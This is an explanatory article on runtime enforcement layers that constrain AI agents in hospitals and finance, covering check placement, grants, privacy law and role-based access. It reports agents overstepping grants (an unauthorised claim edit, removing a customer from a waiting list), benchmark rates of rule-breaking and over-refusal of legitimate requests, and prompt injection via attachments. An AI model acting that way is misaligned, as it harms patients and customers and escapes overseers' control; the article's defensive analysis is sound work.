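# Runtime governance of autonomous AI agents in regulated settings

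## What an enforcement layer does and where it sits

Runtime governance limits what an AI agent does while it works, using software that checks each action before it takes effect. An agent here is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. It may read records, send messages or change database entries. The checking software, called the enforcement layer, sits outside the model and can allow an action, change it, hold it until a person reviews it, or refuse it.

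Runtime governance matters most in hospitals, banks, insurers and other regulated organisations, where a single login often opens far more data than any one task requires. An agent with that login can access all of the same data, and nobody can list its steps in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with conventional software, in which programmers fix the order of operations in code. An agent works out its steps as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read.

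### One turn of an agent

Consider a hospital that uses an agent to handle insurance claims. (The hospital, the agent and the claim are invented.) An insurer has sent a query about claim 4471, which concerns a knee operation, and the agent must answer it. The agent has five tools, which are functions outside the model that it can request:

- `read_record` fetches parts of a patient's medical file.
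- `read_bill` fetches a bill.
- `send_to_insurer` sends a message or document to an insurer.
- `change_claim` edits a claim.
- `export_records` copies records out of the hospital's system in bulk.

The patient's file also holds psychotherapy notes, which have no bearing on the knee. The agent's login opens the whole file.

The turn begins when the hospital's application sends the model the insurer's query, the agent's instructions and a description of the five tools. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request such as `read_bill` with the claim number 4471 as its argument. Nothing has happened to the hospital's data yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The hospital's code extracts the tool name and arguments, runs the function, and sends the result back to the model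 with the conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer with no further tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes the same loop and advises developers to assume that one response may contain several calls, so a check has to cover each of them.

The enforcement layer acts after the model requests a function call and before the function runs. If the model requests `read_bill` for claim 4471, the layer lets the call through. If it requests `read_record` for the entire file, the layer can narrow the call to return only the surgical notes. It can hold a call to `send_to_insurer` until a claims clerk has read the attachment, and it can refuse `export_records`. The application can return the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the agent then continues, perhaps by a permitted route.

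Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's software receives any trace of it. A hospital that wants to check every action itself beforehand has to leave these tools switched off.

### Where a check can sit

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies at least six places where software can intercept an action. These places differ mainly in what information reaches the check.

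| Place | Information available there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments of the proposed call | Calls made by another path escape it |
| In the software that runs the agent | The task, the steps so far, any sub-agents | Works within one framework only |
| Wrapped around a single tool | The arguments of each call | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the tools | The target, the operation, the contents of the credential | May lack the task and the origin of the request |
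| In the operating system or a sandbox | Files, network connections, processes | No notion of what an action means to the hospital |
| In the service that holds the data | The record and the operation | Often only the identity of the credential's holder |

Surapani and colleagues conclude from this that moving a check away from the model and closer to the data gives it more power to block an action but less context for judging it. The hospital's records system is hard to get around, but it receives only a valid login and a patient number, which look the same whatever the agent is working on. A check in the agent's own software can take into account that the task is claim 4471, but it can't protect the records if another script can reach the database without passing through it. They recommend placing checks at several of these points.

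An enforcement layer can also act earlier, when the application tells the model which tools exist. AgentWarden, the system in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), gives the agent only the tools relevant to its task and also intercepts every call. Similarly, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that names a whole tool hides it from the model, while a narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls. The hospital could hide `export_records` this way, but not `read_record`, because the agent needs the surgical notes. The enforcement layer therefore has to examine the arguments in each call to `read_record`.

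### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Before software can refuse an unauthorised action, somebody has to settle what the agent is authorised to do. Zhou and Zhang separate four terms that everyday speech runs together:

- **Authority** is the scope of resources that a principal may access and of effects that it may produce. A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold rights.
- A **permission** is a unit of policy that allows one specific operation or access.
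- A **grant** delegates part of a user's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy.
- An **approval** is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

A claims clerk at the hospital has authority over many claims. When she assigns claim 4471 to the agent, she makes a grant, which might consist of permissions to read the bill, read the surgical notes and send a reply to the insurer named on the claim. If the reply needs to include an X-ray, her supervisor's confirmation would be an approval. The agent's list of tools includes `change_claim`, but this grant does not cover its use. An unauthorised action, such as opening the psychotherapy notes, is one that falls outside the authority given for the current task, even if the agent's login permits it.

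*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission in its glossary as a form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing, and gives "grant" as another word for "authorize". The newer definition also ties the grant to a task and its conditions, because an agent can reach the same goal by routes that need quite different access.

That difference also complicates two principles that Zhou and Zhang trace to the same 1975 paper. Least privilege means that an actor gets only the access its task needs, but what the task needs depends on the plan. One way to answer the insurer is to read the bill and the surgical notes. Another is to export the patient's whole record and search it, and that plan also uses only the permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply the principle to the choice of plan. Among the plans that do the job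 well enough, the agent should look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) all lie within the current grant G, or A(π) ⊆ G. If the agent finds none, the system can propose a wider grant, settle for a reduced outcome or go back to the user.

Complete mediation means that software checks every protected operation. This is difficult with agents because one tool call may trigger several operations. If `send_to_insurer` also sends a copy to an outside mailing contractor, a check that covers only the call's arguments will miss the second disclosure.

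A related rule is to fail closed, which means that the check refuses a call when it cannot reach a decision. If the policy service is down, or the call matches no rule, the claim waits. The argument for this rule is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. An entry missing from a list of allowed actions blocks somebody's work, and somebody complains, whereas an entry missing from a list of forbidden actions lets data out, possibly without anyone noticing.

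### How unauthorised actions arise

The most obvious source is model error. For example, the model might transpose two digits and request the bill for claim 4417, or misread the tool's description and request a complete file.

In overreach towards a goal, by contrast, the action does serve the task. Suppose the agent finds that a code on the bill does not match the surgical notes. Correcting the claim would make its answer tidier, so it calls `change_claim`, which nobody authorised. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking in simulated office work, offers some evidence that this kind of drive makes rule-breaking more likely. It tested agents with and without persistence in their tasks. The model gpt-oss-120b broke rules that it found in documents in 64.9% of cases without persistence and 89.7% with it.

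In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an attachment to the insurer's query, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues analyse this as borrowed authority, because the resulting action runs with the user's rights even though the hidden text has none. The possible damage therefore depends on how much the agent could do at that moment, not on how clever the text is.

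The enforcement layer does not have to determine why the agent made a call. A call to `export_records` is outside the grant for claim 4471 whether a mistake or an attack caused it. Permitted calls with improper content are harder to handle. For example, the agent might paste a line from the psychotherapy notes into an otherwise proper reply to the right insurer. To stop this, the layer needs information about where the data came from, and often rules that cover sequences of steps.

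### Instructing and enforcing

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to leave psychotherapy notes alone. Such instructions considerably reduce violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, measured the effect in simulated workplaces with databases and rules, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. A model wrote requests meant to lead an agent into breaking a rule. Each violation involved a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so the fault lay in the arguments, the data or the circumstances. Without the rules in its prompt, the agent made violating calls in more than 98% of these episodes on both test sets, a rate that was high because the cases were built from violating calls that an agent without the rules had made. With the rules in the prompt, the rate fell to 14.8% on one set and 13.2% on the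 other, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

Other experiments also found only partial compliance, and they suggest that it is rather fragile. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the wording of a rule and what the agent was told about enforcement, and overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Naming a penalty could reduce compliance, apparently because agents then treated breaking the rule as an option with a known consequence rather than as forbidden. Where the rule appears also matters. When *Unfinished-Bench* moved the same rule from the user's instruction into a document in the working environment, violations by Gemma 4 31B rose from 1.5% to 66.0% in runs without persistence. Violations rose for all twelve models, though for six of them by only 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points. This is relevant to hospitals, which keep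 most of their rules in documents. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), a study of written policies for programming agents, cites an earlier evaluation in which four models never obeyed rules that required them to reject a contribution, even when the prompt contained the exact wording.

Sometimes a model breaks a rule because it lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) added organisational rules to the prompt but withheld the details about particular people and files that an agent would need to apply them. Violations fell from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122. A better-behaved model would not necessarily prevent the remaining violations, but software with access to the hospital's records might, because it can check whether a note is a psychotherapy note before the text reaches the model.

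Surapani and colleagues conclude that a prompt is not an enforcement point, because it yields only a probability of compliance, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a decision. They still value training that makes models more obedient, because it leaves fewer bad calls for the outer check to catch. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, where instructions shape what the model tries to do and the surrounding program applies permission rules that determine what it can do. The program evaluates deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a denial always takes precedence.

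A check outside the model can prevent an action outright only if the call passes through the check, the rule expresses what the hospital meant, the facts the rule depends on are right, and the agent cannot alter the rule. *Agenra* (2026), a language and runtime for authorising agents' calls, meets the last condition by installing the rules where nothing a tool returns can rewrite them. It checks each call before the tool runs. If a call requires approval, it verifies that the approval exists and has not already been used for another call, but it cannot verify that the reviewer judged well.

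A separate check is also not enough if it is itself a language model. The guard model that Shang and colleagues trained let violations through in about 8% of hostile episodes and blocked 6 to 7% of legitimate ones. That is better than the prompt alone, and such a guard may be the best available option where a rule exists only in prose. But where somebody can write the rule as code and supply the facts, as with "this agent may read bills only for claim 4471", there is little reason to leave the decision to a model.

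### Three measures

Evaluating an enforcement layer requires three measures. The number of **unauthorised actions carried out** excludes attempts that the layer stopped, which are informative about the model but do not harm the patient. **False denials** are refusals of actions that the task needed and the rules should have allowed. **Task success** is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly with the controls switched on. Zhou and Zhang call for future benchmarks to make a similar distinction between blocked requests, executed violations and permitted plans that the system wrongly rejects.

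Any one of these measures alone misleads. A layer that refuses every request allows no unauthorised actions, but it also stops the agent from answering insurers' queries. Nor does the number of false denials determine whether tasks succeed. An agent wrongly denied access to the surgical notes may find what it needs on the bill and finish the task, while an agent that is never refused may still send a wrong answer. Shang and colleagues measured refusals but not completed tasks, and they point out this limitation in their results.

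A guard's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per call or per run. Shang and colleagues count a hostile episode as a failure if even one violating call runs before the guard blocks anything, because a later block does not undo a disclosure. They count false alarms just as strictly. On an outside benchmark whose runs averaged about 15 calls, their guard blocked at least one call in two-thirds of the innocent runs, though there were only 18. Small error rates per call add up over a long task. If a layer wrongly refuses 2% of calls and the errors are independent, a 15-call task has a 26% chance of at least one false denial.

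## What the law asks of an agent that handles regulated data

A claims clerk who assigns a claim to an agent cannot give the agent more authority than the law gives the hospital. The legal duties bind the hospital, not the agent, so if the agent opens a record without good reason, the hospital is responsible much as it would be if a clerk had opened it.

Most of the binding rules predate agents, and none of them requires an enforcement layer. Software can check some duties directly, such as whether a log exists and how long a hospital keeps it. Other duties depend on words like "necessary", "compatible" and "reasonable". Somebody has to decide what such a word means for a given type of task before software can apply that decision to each tool call.

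### Purpose and necessity in European data protection law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to organisations that are based in the EU or process the personal data of people there. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A hospital in Lyon, for example, would be the controller for all the personal data its agent reads.

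The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) requires the hospital to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. The hospital must also tell patients the purpose when it obtains their data, according to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*. Software can check that the purpose attached to an agent's task is on the hospital's list, but not that the purpose is specific enough, so a listed purpose such as "administration" would pass even though it could cover almost anything.

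The GDPR allows a controller to use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. It treats scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible if the controller applies certain safeguards. A policy that allowed only the original purpose would be simple to enforce, but it would be stricter than the law and would block some legitimate work.

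Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, as quoted in the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles*. "Adequate" means the hospital can also err by using too little data. If the enforcement layer withheld the surgical notes and the agent answered the insurer from the bill alone, the reply might be wrong, and the patient might have to pay as a result.

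For claim 4471, the surgical notes are probably necessary and the psychotherapy notes are not. Software can enforce that distinction once somebody has written it down. A harder case is a line in the surgical notes about an antidepressant, which the anaesthetist needed to know about but the insurer does not. The insurer would receive that line under a policy that selects whole documents.

Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". The controller must use appropriate technical and organisational measures, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. By default, it may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The agent's login opens the whole file whatever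 the task, which is hard to reconcile with that default. Software can check that a new agent starts with no access and gains it only through a grant. The hospital must first judge whether the measures are "appropriate", and a regulator or court will judge this if somebody complains. The answer can change as better controls become available.

Under Article 5(2), the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with these principles. A log of which record the agent opened, for which purpose and under which policy would help the hospital do this. The log would prove that the software applied the policy, but it wouldn't prove that the policy was right.

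### The minimum necessary standard in American health law

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patient data. A hospital may use and disclose this data to obtain payment without asking the patient, so it may reply to the insurer about claim 4471. However, the minimum necessary standard limits how much data it may use or disclose. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the text, describes this as a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to limit the data to what the intended purpose needs. The duty also binds business associates, which are companies that handle patient data on a hospital's behalf. These would normally include a company that runs the agent's model on patient records.

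*Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a guidance page from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists six exemptions from the minimum necessary standard. One covers disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by a provider for that purpose. Payment is not among the six. The treatment exemption does not mention use inside a hospital, but the hospital's own policy may give doctors and nurses access to the entire record as needed if it explicitly says so and includes a justification.

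Psychotherapy notes have a stricter rule, in section 164.508 of the regulation. With narrow exceptions, the hospital needs the patient's written authorisation to use or disclose them, even for payment. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment without authorisation. The other exceptions include the hospital's own training programmes for mental health staff, its defence in a lawsuit brought by the patient, and some disclosures that other laws require.

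The following table applies these rules to the patient in claim 4471.

| Who wants the data, and why | Data | Position under the Privacy Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon at another hospital, for treatment | Whole record without psychotherapy notes | The minimum necessary standard does not apply |
| The hospital's own surgeon, for treatment | Whole record without psychotherapy notes | Allowed if the hospital's policy gives surgeons full access and justifies it |
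| The agent, to answer the insurer | Bill and surgical notes | Allowed, if the query needs both |
| The agent, to answer the insurer | Whole record without psychotherapy notes | Excessive, unless the hospital can justify why this query needs it |
| The agent, to answer the insurer | Psychotherapy notes | Needs the patient's written authorisation |
| The therapist who wrote the notes, for treatment | Psychotherapy notes | Allowed without authorisation |

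The records system receives only a login and a patient number, so it cannot distinguish a surgeon's lawful read from the agent's excessive one. A check also needs the role and the purpose to apply the standard.

The legal definition of psychotherapy notes covers a mental health professional's notes on the content of a counselling session only if the hospital keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. It excludes medication, session times, test results and summaries of the diagnosis or treatment plan. The antidepressant in the surgical notes is therefore ordinary patient data, subject only to the minimum necessary standard. Software can easily enforce the special rule if the hospital stores the notes separately and labels them. But if a therapist types the same words into the general record, they probably lose the special protection, and a software check based on the label will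 not detect them.

HHS's guidance also describes how a hospital should apply the minimum necessary standard, and parts of it translate well into policies. The hospital must identify which classes of staff need which categories of data, and under what conditions. For routine requests and disclosures, it can write a standard protocol instead of reviewing each one, such as "for a query about a surgical claim, send the bill and the operation note". An enforcement layer can check every call against such a protocol.

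The hospital needs to review each non-routine disclosure individually against its own criteria. Suppose the insurer asks whether the patient had knee pain before the policy began. No protocol covers this question, so the layer can hold the reply, but somebody still has to decide which older records are relevant. The hospital should not let the agent decide whether a request is routine, because the agent would skip the review if it mistook a non-routine request for a routine one.

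The insurer might instead ask for the complete file. Because HIPAA also covers health insurers, the Privacy Rule lets the hospital rely on the insurer's judgement about how much data it needs, as long as that reliance is reasonable in the circumstances. The hospital may always decide for itself instead. Software can verify that the request came from the insurer named on the claim, which also helps against a forged attachment, but it cannot verify that the insurer needs the complete file to settle a question about the patient's knee.

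### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as assessing creditworthiness or setting health insurance prices, and AI in products that already need safety approval from an outside body, including many medical devices.

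These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus of 2026, which amended the Act, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Several papers and articles from 2026 still give August 2026, the original date for the listed purposes.

An agent that only answers an insurer's queries about bills probably falls outside both groups. An insurer's agent that helps set a patient's premium would fall within the first. If a hospital later gives its agent wider work, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, the agent could move into the high-risk class even if the model stays the same.

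Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act does not specify an entry for every tool call, although an enforcement layer could record each one. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Software can check both duties almost completely. The hospital has to be careful about what the logs contain, because a log that copies every record the agent reads becomes a second store of health data, to which data minimisation also applies.

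Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust its output too readily, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The article does not require a person to approve every action. Article 26 also requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software can confirm that a stop function works and that an approval came before a message went out, but not that the approver understood what she was approving.

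### What financial regulators have published

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant section, FINRA's *GenAI*, lists the risks that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", misuse sensitive data, and take many steps that are hard to trace afterwards. Some may also lack industry knowledge or pursue badly designed rewards that harm investors.

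FINRA responds to these risks by listing points that firms "may wish to consider", including how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data, where to place human oversight, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what the agent does. An enforcement layer could help with all of these, but none is a new duty. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later article by FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, describes types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including agents that carry out trades. According to its disclaimer, the article creates no new requirements and relieves firms of no existing ones.

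FINRA's binding rules predate AI agents, but they are meant to be technology-neutral, so they apply to agents as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a "reasonably designed" supervisory system that fits its business. Software can show that a firm's controls ran on every trade, but whether those controls were reasonably designed depends on the firm, its customers and what could go wrong.

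The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, takes a similar approach. Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that examiners will check whether firms' operations and controls match what they have told investors about their use of AI. A brokerage firm that advertised human approval of every trade would have to show that its software required that approval. The legal standards have not changed, although the SEC now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, in line with Executive Order 14434. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also published AI guidance, which the law firm Dechert (2026) describes as a collection of good and poor practices that explains existing duties without setting prescriptive requirements.

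### The joint guidance of six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is much more specific about controls. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and NCSC-NZ's notice in New Zealand, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), gives its date as 1 May 2026. The document is advice, not law, and its disclaimer says the material is general and should not be treated as legal advice.

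The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out using an agent for claim 4471, because a reply about somebody's operation involves sensitive data however small the task. The agencies do allow for gradual deployment, in which an organisation classifies actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility and widens an agent's access in phases. But a hospital that lets an agent read surgical notes is still going further than the agencies advise. That alone doesn't break the law, but the hospital should be able to explain why its controls justify giving the agent this access.

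Many of the detailed recommendations suit an enforcement layer well. The agencies want a central policy service to verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent runs. In their invented example, an organisation checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component and reaches functions that should have needed a fresh check, because the agent still relies on the old decisions. For the hospital, permission to read the bill for claim 4471 at nine o'clock should no longer be valid at noon if the clerk has closed the claim.

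The agencies also recommend that each agent have its own identity instead of sharing a login, and that its credentials expire when the job is done. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs. Software can test for each of these. The agencies also advise that a system stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, which resembles failing closed.

Under the guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, decide when human approval is required. Actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse should wait for a person. Software can hold listed actions for approval, but people have to write the list, and it will not include actions that nobody foresaw. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to a case of this kind. An agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had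 not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

The agencies recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. The results of Shang and colleagues suggest that a guard that is itself a language model will let some violations through, so it makes more sense as an extra layer than as a replacement for rules in code. The agencies also advise against relying on any single mechanism.

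### The state of NIST's project on agent identity

Official technical standards for agents are at a much earlier stage. On 5 February, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked organisations how they use agents, which standards they follow and how they identify, authorise and audit agents, and accepted comments until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session notice.

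In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has released a summary of the responses and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, but it has not yet developed a draft project description. A hospital therefore cannot point to a finished standard from this project to show that its agent's permissions are sound. It can still fix the basics in the meantime. In a post drawn from the public comments, NIST observes that many of the weaknesses in how organisations identify and authorise agents have troubled identity systems for decades.

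### Duties that resist automation

The clearest example of a duty that software cannot discharge alone is the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. It applies when a controller wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither the person's consent nor a suitable law to rely on. The controller must consider, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
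- the nature of the data, in particular whether it is sensitive, as health data is;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- the safeguards in place, which may include encryption or replacing names with codes.

Suppose the hospital wants its agent to search old claim files for billing errors. The hospital has a good case that this purpose is compatible with the original one. The two purposes are close, the patient would probably expect the search, and the likely consequence is a corrected bill. The data is sensitive, but the agent needs little of it.

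Now suppose the hospital wants the agent to search the same files for patients who might buy a private rehabilitation programme. The data, tool calls and safeguards could all be the same. But the patients gave their information to receive treatment and have it paid for, and they might reasonably object to a sales offer based on their operations. This purpose is much harder to defend, and because it involves health data, the hospital would also need to meet the separate conditions of Article 9.

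Software can supply some of the facts for this test, such as whether the data concerns health and whether encryption is on. It cannot reliably establish what a patient would expect or how much weight a consequence deserves. The law gives no formula for combining the five factors and allows others to be considered. A language model could draft the assessment, but the hospital would remain responsible for the conclusion under Article 5(2). Once a person has decided, the layer can apply the decision as a rule to every call. Purpose binding concerns rules of this kind.

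The minimum necessary standard has a similar gap between making a decision and applying it. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS, 2016) advised HHS to require organisations to adopt a list of criteria, a procedure for judging requests against them, and a governance structure to oversee the process. It also recommended leaving the exemption for treatment unchanged. The advice did not itself change the law, but a hospital has to do this work if its agent is to have sensible limits. For claim 4471, someone who knows billing and privacy has to decide what information a knee claim needs, record the reasons, and review the decision when insurers start asking different questions.

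## Roles and what the agent is shown

Once someone at the hospital has decided what a knee claim needs, the software has to connect that decision to the people who work on claims, which organisations usually do by job. In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as claims clerk or surgeon, and then assigns people to it. When a clerk leaves, the administrator removes her from the role instead of having to find each of her permissions.

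### The original model

Since at least the 1970s, some applications have limited access by job, each in its own way. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed a general model. In this model, a role is a set of transactions that a user or group can perform within an organisation. A transaction combines a procedure with the data it uses, so "read the savings file" is a transaction but "read" alone is not. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor can prescribe medicine, and a pharmacist can dispense it but not prescribe it. The doctor cannot pass the right to prescribe on to a nurse, because the hospital assigns that right through its policy.

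The model has three basic rules. They apply to a subject *s*, which is a user or a program working for one:

1. **Role assignment.** The subject can execute a transaction only if it has an active role, AR(s).
2. **Role authorisation.** The active role must be among the roles authorised for the subject, or AR(s) ⊆ RA(s).
3. **Transaction authorisation.** The subject can execute transaction *t* only if *t* is authorised for the active role, or t ∈ TA(AR(s)).

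Because the third rule is worded "only if", it excludes every transaction outside the role but does not guarantee the subject every transaction inside it, so an organisation can add further conditions. NIST (1995) gives the example of a night surgical nurse who can only add surgical information to a patient's record, from a workstation in the operating theatre, while on duty there between midnight and 8 a.m.

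Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, added the idea of a session, in which a user activates some of her roles and receives only their combined permissions. A clerk who is also a supervisor can leave the supervisor role inactive until she needs it. For simplicity, they treat users as human beings but note that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". Their basic model lets the user choose which roles to activate. With a claims agent, the clerk or the hospital's application should make that choice, because an agent that could activate the supervisor role might follow instructions in a forged attachment to do so.

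### Role-based context

Access control normally governs what a program does to data. With an agent, the hospital must also consider what the model reads, because anything in the model's context (the text it receives before producing each output) can reappear in a later message or tool call. Role-based context limits what the agent is shown and what it may do, according to the role of the person it works for. An agent working for a claims clerk receives no psychotherapy notes, and no notes it saved during an earlier session with a doctor.

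A simpler approach is to give the model everything and state the user's role in the prompt. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works for questions about databases. They took two public sets of questions, Spider and BIRD, and defined four roles for each database, ranging from full access to access to a few non-sensitive tables. The model received a question, the structure of the database and the role's permissions, and had to write a query if the role allowed one and refuse otherwise.

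With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the forbidden requests on Spider and 76% on BIRD, but 35% of its refusals on BIRD blocked legitimate requests. Llama 3.1 8B caught only 58% of forbidden requests on Spider. Results improved when one model call wrote the query and a separate call checked it against the role's permissions. GPT-4o-mini then caught 86% of forbidden requests on Spider and 95% on BIRD.

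These models are old and mostly small, and current ones would probably do better. Klisura and colleagues worked out which answers were correct with an ordinary program, rather than a model, that compared the tables and columns in each reference query with the role's permissions. A hospital whose rules concern tables and columns could run the same kind of program on each query before it reaches the database.

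Training a model on roles does not remove the problem either. In three set-ups from *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), the rate of wrongly granted access ranged from 18% to 28%, although the rate for one varied widely.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Many agents find material through retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's context. Permission-filtered retrieval restricts that search to documents the user may read. It works as follows:

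1. When the hospital adds a document to the store, software splits it into passages and attaches the document's access rules to each one.
2. When the agent requests a search, the enforcement layer takes the clerk's identity and role from her login. It ignores any role that the model mentions in the search text.
3. The search covers only passages that the role may read, and only those passages can reach the model.

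The software should filter out forbidden records before ranking the rest. If it instead picks the ten best matches from the whole store and then removes the forbidden ones, all ten might be psychotherapy notes. The agent would then receive nothing, even if the eleventh match was the surgical note it needed.

The access rules in the store are also copies. If the hospital reclassifies a note on Monday and the store updates on Friday, the old rule applies in between. The enforcement layer can prevent this by checking each selected passage against the records system before passing it on, though this adds some delay.

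### The Security Context

Like every other check in the system, this kind of filter needs reliable information about who is asking. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose keeping this information in a single record. Their setting is the security team of a financial institution, where one analyst may start a task that involves reading sensitive evidence and creates obligations for the whole institution.

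**Creation.** The software creates a record, called the Security Context, whenever work enters the system. The work may begin with a chat message, a security alert, an automatic message from another system, a scheduled job, or a call from the command line or another program. The record is typed, meaning each field accepts only a defined kind of value. It names the organisation, user and role, and lists the data, classification level, tools and sections of the document store that the work may use. It also states how the work began and when the record expires.

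The record cannot change while the work is under way. If the main agent gives part of the job to a specialist sub-agent, the sub-agent may receive a narrower version of the record but never a broader one. The sub-agents all run inside one shared system, which enforces the rules rather than leaving that to them.

**Denial.** The shared system checks the record at every boundary and refuses the action if the record is missing. The main checks are these:

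| Action | Fields or rules checked |
|---|---|
| Starting an agent | Role, allowed tools |
| Retrieving a document | Permitted sections of the store, classification |
| Calling a tool | Allowed tools, required format of the arguments |
| Reading or writing memory | Organisation, data scope |
| Producing a report | Scope of the findings, regulatory template |
| Displaying a result | Role, data scope |

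Each refusal goes into a log with the rule the action broke. If the hospital adopted this design, the clerk's message about claim 4471 would produce a record listing the role of claims clerk and access to bills and surgical notes. A search of the psychotherapy section would fail and be logged with the rule it broke.

The institution can also write a profile of its terminology, contacts and procedures, which the software adds to the model's prompt. The profile never grants permissions, so someone who edited it could mislead the agent but not widen its access.

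Fatouros and colleagues have specified this design but not tested it. Their planned evaluation includes attempts to break the rule at every checkpoint, all of which the system must refuse. They also state that the record defends only against actions outside its scope. If a hidden instruction in a permitted document leads the agent to make a permitted call with valid arguments, the checks in the table will allow the call. For such cases they rely on additional filters and human review.

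### Whose authority the agent uses

The Security Context names a user, but the hospital's records system responds to whatever login the agent presents. An agent can hold authority in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the records system's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | Everything the account can open, whoever is asking | The account |
| The user's own rights | Everything the clerk can open | The clerk, even when the agent acted |
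| An identity of its own, limited by the user's | Only what both the agent and the clerk may open | The agent and the clerk |

A service account is the easiest option to set up, but it needs enough access to serve every user. If the agent serves both doctors and clerks, the account can open medical records that clerks may not read, even when a clerk is using the agent. Running the agent with the clerk's rights prevents this, but it also lets the agent do everything the clerk can do, including tasks the hospital wants only people to perform.

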